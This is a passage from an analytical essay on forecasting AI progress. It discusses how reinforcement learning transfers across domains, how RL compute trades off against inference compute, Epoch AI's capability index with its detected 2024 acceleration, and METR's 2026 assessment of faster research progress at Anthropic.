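$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x')\propto \pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

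where the $x_i$ are the training problems and $c(x',x_i)$ measures how similar the new problem is to each of them in the model's internal representation. Suppose there is one training problem, RL raises the odds of using algebra instead of exhaustive search ninefold on it, and the similarity is 0.5. The odds of algebra on the new problem then triple, because $9^{0.5}=3$. If the model had used each method half the time, it would now use algebra 75% of the time. That helps if algebra works on the new problem and hurts if only a search does.

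The researchers looked for such shifts in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question. After maths training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, though 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't confirm the formula. Nobody outside a lab could measure the similarities for a commercial model.

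Training also changed which problems the models could solve at all. On BoxNet, a set of 100 puzzles about moving coloured boxes, maths-only RL raised the number that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51. Adding code to the training raised it to 67. Gemma's average success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the number of puzzles it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30. On one of these, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts before RL to 749 afterwards, which no one could have predicted from a list of its training subjects.

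On CodeContests, mixed training raised Qwen's single-attempt success but reduced its coverage, the number of problems it solved at least once, from 238 to 228 out of 377. On AIME, coverage rose for one year's problems and fell for another's, but each change came from only two questions, so these results are weak evidence.

To test how well such effects can be forecast, Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve (their log-sigmoid law) and a straight line in the logarithm of compute (log-linear) to the first 200 steps, then continued both Qwen runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps well. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests and for the average, but less so for coding and planning. The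 estimated ceiling also depended on how compute was measured. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, it was 48.5% using GPU-hours and 38.0% using training steps.

Other experiments also found some transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that RL carried over to unfamiliar rules and images better than imitation training did, and Huan and colleagues (2025), who found broader transfer from maths RL than from imitating maths solutions. In Cheng and colleagues' own comparison, training Gemma to imitate 40,000 worked maths solutions made it worse on all 14 other tests. They also cite *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which found that transfer varies with the training domain and task difficulty. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks transfer less well than others, which may be why demand for them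 seems to be shrinking.

Training on one skill probably improves related skills most easily. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. The model still scored 70% in OpenAI's comparison on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Pretraining text about security and practice in programming may both have contributed. Developers therefore cannot rely on leaving a domain out of RL to prevent a model from becoming capable in it.

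### General problem-solving or one skill at a time

Patel describes the leading labs as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce a general problem-solver that could work on an open-ended project for weeks and recover from its mistakes. Supporters of this approach accept that models need far more practice than people do, but point out that a developer pays for training once and then uses the result in billions of conversations. With enough working memory, a model might also learn a new job within a single session.

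On this view, untrained abilities should appear soon after trained ones, and several could appear together. A forecaster could use a broad capability trend to predict when models will be able to do even work for which nobody has built a training environment. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar situations, while Opus 5 scored 30.2%. This is some evidence for the view, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had ruled out training on similar puzzles.

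Patel doubts that the bet will pay off. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that labs would not spend so much on teaching models to use Excel or a web browser if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He gave the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a lab could easily train a model to do that. Patel answered that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between workplaces and from day to day, so building separate training for each is not worthwhile.

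The argument from the labs' spending is weaker than the one from the biologist's work. A company with customers today has reason to train its model to use Excel even if it expects to have a model that learns better in two years, and Patel agrees that training models on common tools in advance makes sense. He also suspects that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Opus 4.8 fell from 83.5% on short tasks to 20.6% on long ones, which seems to support him, though longer tasks also offer more chances to fail. The long tasks take people about 48 times as long, and a model with an 83.5% chance of completing each short task would almost never complete 48 in a row. Opus 4.8 did much better than this crude calculation predicts, so at least some of its reliability carried over, or Anthropic had also trained it on long tasks.

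If Patel is right, when an ability appears depends on when someone builds training tasks for it. Abilities for work that a developer can copy and replay would come first. Running a business, winning court cases and managing an election campaign would come much later, because results take months or years and nobody can rerun the same events repeatedly. In December 2025, Patel expected AI that learns as people do within "the next decade or two", with useful but incomplete automation before then.

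The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asks whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a large collection of particular skills. People who are good at maths tend to learn other hard jobs well, but Hanson bets that this is because their brains are faster and more reliable, not because they know a few general tricks. If so, an AI that became superhuman at maths and coding would not learn most other jobs much faster. He thinks even runaway progress in those two fields would take decades to spread through the economy.

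Hanson's forecast of "decades" is about economic use, which can lag well behind ability, as it has with earlier general-purpose technologies. Patel rejects that explanation for AI's limited use so far. He argues that companies hire capable strangers all the time and would adopt a capable AI even faster, so slow adoption suggests that AI still lacks some abilities. He therefore treats slow adoption as evidence about when those abilities will arrive, whereas on Hanson's account it could continue for years after they do.

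In the transfer experiments, training on maths improved planning in one model and harmed it in another. This is more transfer than we would expect if the skills were strictly separate, but it is less reliable than we would expect from a general problem-solver. For now, forecasters have better grounds for predicting when models will gain abilities close to those that labs already train, such as completing longer office tasks, than for predicting when they will do work that they can't practise repeatedly in training.

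## How compute spent on each answer complicates forecasts

A model's test score depends on both its training and how much computation it is allowed before answering. In RL, models often earn the reward by working through more steps, checking them and starting again, so they learn to reason at greater length and to make good use of it. Testers and customers can then choose how much inference compute (the computation used to answer) to allow for each question. In his lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls that before reasoning models, training costs had grown rapidly but a question to ChatGPT still cost less than a penny.

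### One model, many scores

On many reasoning tests, the score $S$ rises by about the same number of points each time inference compute $C$ grows tenfold:

$$S\approx a+b\log_{10}C$$

For OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics competition, $b$ was about 30 points, so a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. If the lowest compute setting cost 10 cents per question, a tester who allowed 10 cents would report 20% for the same model that would score 50% with a dollar and 80% with ten dollars. The straight line is only the middle of an S-curve, and on some tests a model levels off well below 80%.

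A forecast of when AI will reach a given score therefore needs to state a budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, while in December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. AI had therefore reached 27% by April under a limit of 50 million tokens, but under a limit of 6 million this comparison doesn't show it doing so until December, although another model may have got there in between. It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or money. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

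Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. If it falls by a factor $f$ each year, someone with a budget $k$ times smaller has to wait

$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\log k}{\log f}.$$

A tenfold smaller budget per attempt delays the date a capability appears by 1 to 1.4 years, and a hundredfold smaller one delays it by 2 to 2.9 years. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could therefore give dates two years apart because one assumes $100 per attempt and the other assumes $1. The larger budget is often the relevant one for dangerous capabilities, since a government or a well-funded criminal group may spend far more on one attempt than an ordinary tester would.

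### Comparing longer training with longer answers

A developer can raise a model's score by running more RL or by letting the model reason for longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), using charts that OpenAI had published.

He started with a pair of charts from the launch of o1 in September 2024. One plots the model's AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version included relative values, which confirmed that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the RL line is roughly half as steep.

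Half the slope on a logarithmic scale means that RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute to produce the same gain. To match the gain from multiplying inference compute by $m$, a developer has to multiply RL compute by about $m^2$. Tripling inference compute therefore gives about the same gain as multiplying RL compute by 10, and multiplying inference compute by 100 gives about the same gain as multiplying RL compute by 10,000.

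Ord checked the result against a chart from the launch of o3, which covers three tenfold increases in RL compute during o1's training and one more during o3's. Over those four increases, a factor of 10,000 in total, the score rose from about 26% to 88%. At the slope of the o1 chart, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the RL compute, and at the slope of the o3 chart, about 7,400 times. Small errors in reading a slope produce large errors in the multiple, so 10,000 is best treated as a rule of thumb.

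Later models give the rule some further support. o3 was trained with ten times o1's RL compute and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. On two other tests, in software engineering and science, GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens. Ord notes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but the comparison can't test the rule because there is no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

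Ord connects the shallow slope with how little information RL gains from each unit of compute. This disadvantage can make the slope shallower only if it grows during training. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute at every point, its line would lie further to the right on the chart but would be just as steep. Longer attempts are one way the disadvantage could grow. The average response of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of training steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. A developer could avoid this by limiting the length of attempts, but in Khatri and colleagues' runs a higher limit led to a higher RL ceiling.

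### When more RL stops being cheap

The scaling that Ord describes is affordable only when it starts from a small base. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $10,000 on its first RL run. Increasing RL 10,000-fold would raise the cost of RL to $100 million, which only doubles the total. Another 10,000-fold increase would raise it to $1 trillion.

Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but not quite there. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training costs by 5.5, and each later tenfold increase multiplies them by almost ten.

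Ord also compared RL with the older method of scaling up pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's rule means about a million times more RL compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a millionfold increase would require 200 billion chips. Ord calls this estimate an educated guess, and it combines several rough estimates.

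Longer answers cost the developer money every time someone uses the model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on answering questions. Tripling the tokens per answer adds $2 billion a year. Getting the same gain from ten times as much RL adds $90 million if the previous RL run cost $10 million, but $9 billion if it cost $1 billion. A company would therefore favour RL at first and longer answers later. The supply of chips also limits how long answers can be. Transformer mentions an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. At that share, tripling the length of every answer would have required 132% of the company's compute.

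### Longer answers or better ones

In another analysis published earlier that October, Ord asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage remains when its answers are no longer than its predecessor's. He used data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg had gathered for Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point.

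One researcher plotted a reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. At the length of an older model's answers, the line was slightly above the older model's score, so only a small part of the reasoning model's gain remained at equal length. The rest came from longer answers, which were up to about 30 times as long on the MATH problems.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
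|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the improvement to RL, based on how the reasoning model performed with its hidden reasoning switched off. Ord objects that even then the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from the longer output.

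The most obvious weakness of Ord's method is that Anthropic might have changed the pretrained model between versions. The two Sonnets have equal pretraining loss, which makes this less likely. If the newer pretrained model were better, it would account for some of the gain at equal length, leaving even less to credit to RL. The losses of o1 and o3 are also nearly equal, which supports Ord's comparison between them.

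The two parts of the gain are not independent. As Ord acknowledges, RL taught the model to use 30 times as many tokens productively, so a developer could not have skipped the RL and obtained the larger part of the gain by asking for longer answers. The split is more useful for working out who will pay for an improvement than for explaining what caused it. It also comes from testing one pair of models from one company on maths and science questions, so it may not apply to agents that spend hours using software.

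### How far the 10,000-fold figure can be trusted

Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument but considers the evidence for his ratio weak, because it depends on slopes read from a few points on a company's promotional charts. RL methods have also improved since o1. In one published comparison, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method, though the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope had also doubled, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times as much. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small share of total costs.

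The exchange rate between RL and inference compute doesn't apply to tasks that the earlier model can't do with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI says this is true of many of the long tasks in METR's tests. Forecasters can't assume that a larger inference budget would make up for missing RL on these tasks. Even after RL makes such a task possible, the model usually has to take many steps to complete it, so the user still pays for long outputs.

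Those costs may fall. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on cheaper chips. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of an AI that can first copy a complex web application for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline it considers plausible, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. It cautions that smaller models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured decline may overstate the real one. Falling costs shorten the wait between the date when an ability first appears at any price and the date when most people can afford it, but they don't make the ability first appear any sooner.

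### Two forecasts of a slowdown

In May 2025, Josh You published an early forecast of RL compute for Epoch AI, *How far can reasoning models scale*. It starts from OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to RL. The two models came four months apart. The forecast uses DeepSeek-R1 as a guide to the absolute scale, because R1 performed about as well as o1 and DeepSeek had described its training. A colleague of Josh You had estimated R1's RL compute at about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded $10^{26}$. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close this gap of about 170 times in seven to eleven months.

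Josh You concluded that RL compute would probably catch up with total training compute by 2026 and then grow only about fourfold a year, as fast as training compute in general. He added that progress in reasoning models might slow as well. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presented this possibility as a definite prediction. He had also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains and would continue to do so after compute growth slowed.

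The starting point was also uncertain. You's figure for R1 is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. But at the assumed rate of growth, even a fivefold error changes the forecast date by only two to four months.

Ord expected a similar limit. In October 2025 he thought a further tenfold increase in RL might produce one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. In the November version he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase, after which scaling RL further would become expensive. Because he believed pretraining had also stalled, he suggested that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, made a related guess that progress would return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took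 up a large share of compute.

The prediction about RL compute has held up fairly well, as far as outsiders can tell. xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute equal to pretraining compute in July 2025, and Cursor's coding models later used much more compute for RL than for pretraining. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis still described the labs as intensely focused on increasing RL compute. But the original growth rate could not continue. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every five months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have reached about $10^{28}$ operations by October 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ for all their training, including RL. Total spending on compute grew at about the rate You had assumed for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it grew fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

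METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to internal data. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

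Ord and You were therefore roughly right about the limit on RL compute, but progress depended too little on RL compute for that limit to cause the slowdown they forecast. Ord's assumption about pretraining was also wrong. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026, partly because of investment in compute, so developers could evidently still improve models by adding compute. There were signs of this when Ord was writing, as Transformer reported that same October that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

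What replaced growth in RL compute is less clear. METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to its use of AI in research, but, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, it also thinks that other causes "likely played a large role" in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments deserves much of the credit. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

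$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

With labour unchanged, quadrupling research compute would multiply the pace of progress by about 1.9. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. On this view, compute still drives progress, but a forecaster who looks only at the size of the final training run will miss the effect of research compute.

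The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later than OpenAI's. This would weaken the evidence that AI research assistants caused the acceleration, but it wouldn't support the forecast of a slowdown. By nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's faster pace remained roughly constant after 2024, whereas a one-time gain from cheap RL should have faded.

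METR saw Anthropic's figures for RL, pretraining and training compute, the data needed to choose between these explanations. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

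## Extrapolating a combined capability score over time

Forecasters outside the labs rarely see the spending on RL, pretraining and research behind a new model, but they can extend the trend in published test results. A single benchmark is a poor basis for this, because most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, and some within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score.

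### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ depends on three numbers:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. It is large if all the questions are about equally hard, and small if the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

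The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4. The capability scores are Ho and colleagues' estimates, except for the one in the last row, which is also invented.

| Model | Capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 2 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
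| Later model | 3.20 | 99% | 69% |

The easier benchmark separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 well, but its score barely changes with the next improvement, which raises the score on the harder benchmark by 49 points. GPT-5 has an informative score on both, so it links them. A forecaster can then compare GPT-4 with the later model even if the two have no benchmark in common, and can keep extending the scale as old benchmarks stop distinguishing new models, as long as enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

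Ho and colleagues worked backwards from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points.

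A single number can't describe a model fully, especially when developers use RL to improve chosen skills. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

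The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, which are also easy to train with RL, so the index may rise faster than ability in work that is harder to check.

### A forecast made just before reasoning models

The formula doesn't include dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to grow steadily. The estimates still rise in roughly a straight line over time. Among models that set a record on release, capability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

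Ho and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on the hardest case they could find. They took the trend as it stood around September 2024, when OpenAI was introducing its first reasoning models, and extended it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, so the trend had been fitted with almost no information about the method behind that progress.

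Ho and colleagues give no single figure for the error, but their growth rates show how much the choice of starting data matters. Before April 2024, capability grew by 0.352 units a year. A forecaster who applied that rate to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024, would have predicted about 2.2 for August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.65 that month, so the forecast would have been about 0.44 units too low, or almost ten months of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues' own line was presumably steeper, since they call their error slight.

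This is a fairly good result for a method that ignores causes. Someone who predicted GPT-5 from OpenAI's pretraining loss alone would have expected very little improvement over GPT-4. But the result comes from one backtest over one year, and Ho and colleagues warn that a slowdown in compute growth or AI help with research could change the trend again.

### The acceleration of 2024

The low forecast suggests that progress sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI tried to estimate when. It used the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change of pace, fitting two straight lines that met on each date. The total squared error was smallest for 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

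With only 17 points, the estimate is imprecise. When the researchers recalculated it on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates for the speed-up fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. In 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on how strongly the comparison penalised the extra line, two lines fit the data better than one. The researchers did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, so the result is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up abruptly.

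This type of analysis also often produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues found almost the same acceleration with their own version, but when they ran it on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag a possible change and then looking for other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supplied some of that evidence. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each data series, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several curves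 that steepen over time did about as well, and such curves can give very different forecasts a few years ahead.

The estimated start in April 2024 is five months before the release of the first reasoning model, but the method could explain part of the gap. The analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could not reproduce a sudden jump. If reasoning models raised the best score all at once, the second line would have to start climbing before their release to reach their scores.

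Some of the rise came earlier, though. The best score rose only slightly in the year after GPT-4, from 125.8 points in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, then reached 132.3 in May. The uncertainty range around that score is almost nine points wide, so part of the increase may be noise. By December, o1 had reached 142.3, a much larger gain.

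Even if reasoning models caused most of the acceleration, a chart of scores over time can't show how much came from heavier RL and how much from longer answers, because the two arrived within a few months of each other.

Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on working under such tight limits, which would fit the idea that scores accelerated where developers concentrated their training. But the WeirdML data includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of pace.

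### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether progress at Anthropic had sped up again. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of how much Anthropic spent running AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR based that range on its judgement of all the evidence. Its narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8, around an estimate of 1.9, covers only the growth of scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

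This uncertainty changes the forecast dates considerably. An improvement that would have taken two years at the earlier rate takes about 13 months if progress is 1.9 times as fast. It takes 16 months at 1.5 times the earlier rate and less than nine months at 2.8 times. A forecaster can't just multiply METR's doubling by the 2024 acceleration, because the ECI trend follows the best models from any developer and METR studied only Anthropic.

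Much of the evidence for the change of pace comes from models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The estimated acceleration rose quickly as new models arrived, from at least 1.5 times when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 times in METR's estimate.

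Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants rather than handing whole projects over to them. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

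Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but didn't say by how much.

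uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces, in German, METR's reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Even with the unredacted data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

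### What could have caused the faster progress

METR's explanation has several alternatives, some of which overlap with it. For example, if AI assistants help researchers work faster, the researchers may use the extra time to improve RL or pretraining. RL could then directly raise the score, even though RL improved so quickly because of AI assistance.

One rival explanation is the one-time gain from RL that nostalgebraist suggested. Popst makes a similar case in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum and points out that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. AI assistance therefore can't explain the 2024 acceleration, so progress can speed up considerably without it. This is weaker evidence about 2026, when the tools were far better, but it makes the late-2025 part of Anthropic's acceleration harder to interpret.

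Larger training runs could also explain the acceleration. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration.

A rough calculation supports METR on this point. Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute $F$ by

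$$C=k\ln F+b,$$

where $b$ rises as methods improve. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated $k$ at 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year. The remaining 0.25 units of yearly progress would take about 4.5 times more compute each year, close to the actual growth in training compute. For compute alone to raise the total from 0.55 units a year to 1.9 times that rate, it would have to grow about 85-fold every year. The estimate of $k$ is uncertain, but no plausible value would bring this down to something a developer could afford for long.

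This does not rule out better pretraining, because improved data and algorithms can produce a stronger pretrained model with the same compute. At OpenAI, at least, pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

The case for AI-assisted research rests partly on code output at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

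By Tadepalli's formula, doubling researchers' output with the same research compute would make progress 1.46 times as fast. Making it 1.9 times as fast would take about 3.2 times the output. Kwa's lower limit of two is therefore compatible with METR's attribution but doesn't establish it.

Finally, developers may be improving scores more than abilities. RL on tasks that resemble the benchmarks would do this even if nobody intended it, and Anthropic runs the AECI index on its own models. Cotra and Denain found no comparable acceleration in the public ECI during 2026. This could mean that AECI exaggerates Anthropic's progress, or only that the public index lacks the unreleased models and includes slower competitors.

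### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could separate the effects of pretraining and RL by training an old and a new pretrained model with both an old and a new RL recipe. Suppose the old model scores 150 with the old recipe and 156 with the new one, while the new model scores 154 with the old recipe and 164 with the new one. The new recipe alone adds six points, the new pretrained model alone adds four, and using both adds four more than the sum of those gains. Running all four combinations with the same inference compute would also show how much of the gain comes from longer answers.

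A developer could measure the effect of AI assistance by giving a new model to some randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others, then comparing how quickly each team made training more efficient. METR's data included staff reports and spending on agents over time, but such records can be misleading. A team may spend heavily on AI because its project is already going well.

Fresh tests would help detect tuning. Testers could write tasks after both an old and a new model finish training, keep them private, and include work that only an expert can judge. If the new model's lead is much smaller on these tasks than on AECI, RL has probably raised the index more than general ability.

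The scores of the next few models will also help, because a one-time gain from RL should fade once developers can no longer increase RL compute cheaply, while AI-assisted research should keep progress fast and might speed it up further. But a slowdown would not be clear evidence of a one-time gain if companies slowed down deliberately. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR was still at work.

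### Gaps in the public record

Researchers outside the labs have little data to test these explanations. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. He collected data on 62 models up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, had no compute figure.

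These gaps depend on whether a model is open or closed. Open models usually have a compute estimate, but none in the sample had a time horizon. Closed models often have a time horizon but no compute estimate. The seven complete cases are older closed models whose compute outsiders could estimate, so a forecaster who fits a curve to them is using an unrepresentative sample. The 2026 acceleration involves recent closed models, so the public data can't show how much of a gain came from compute.

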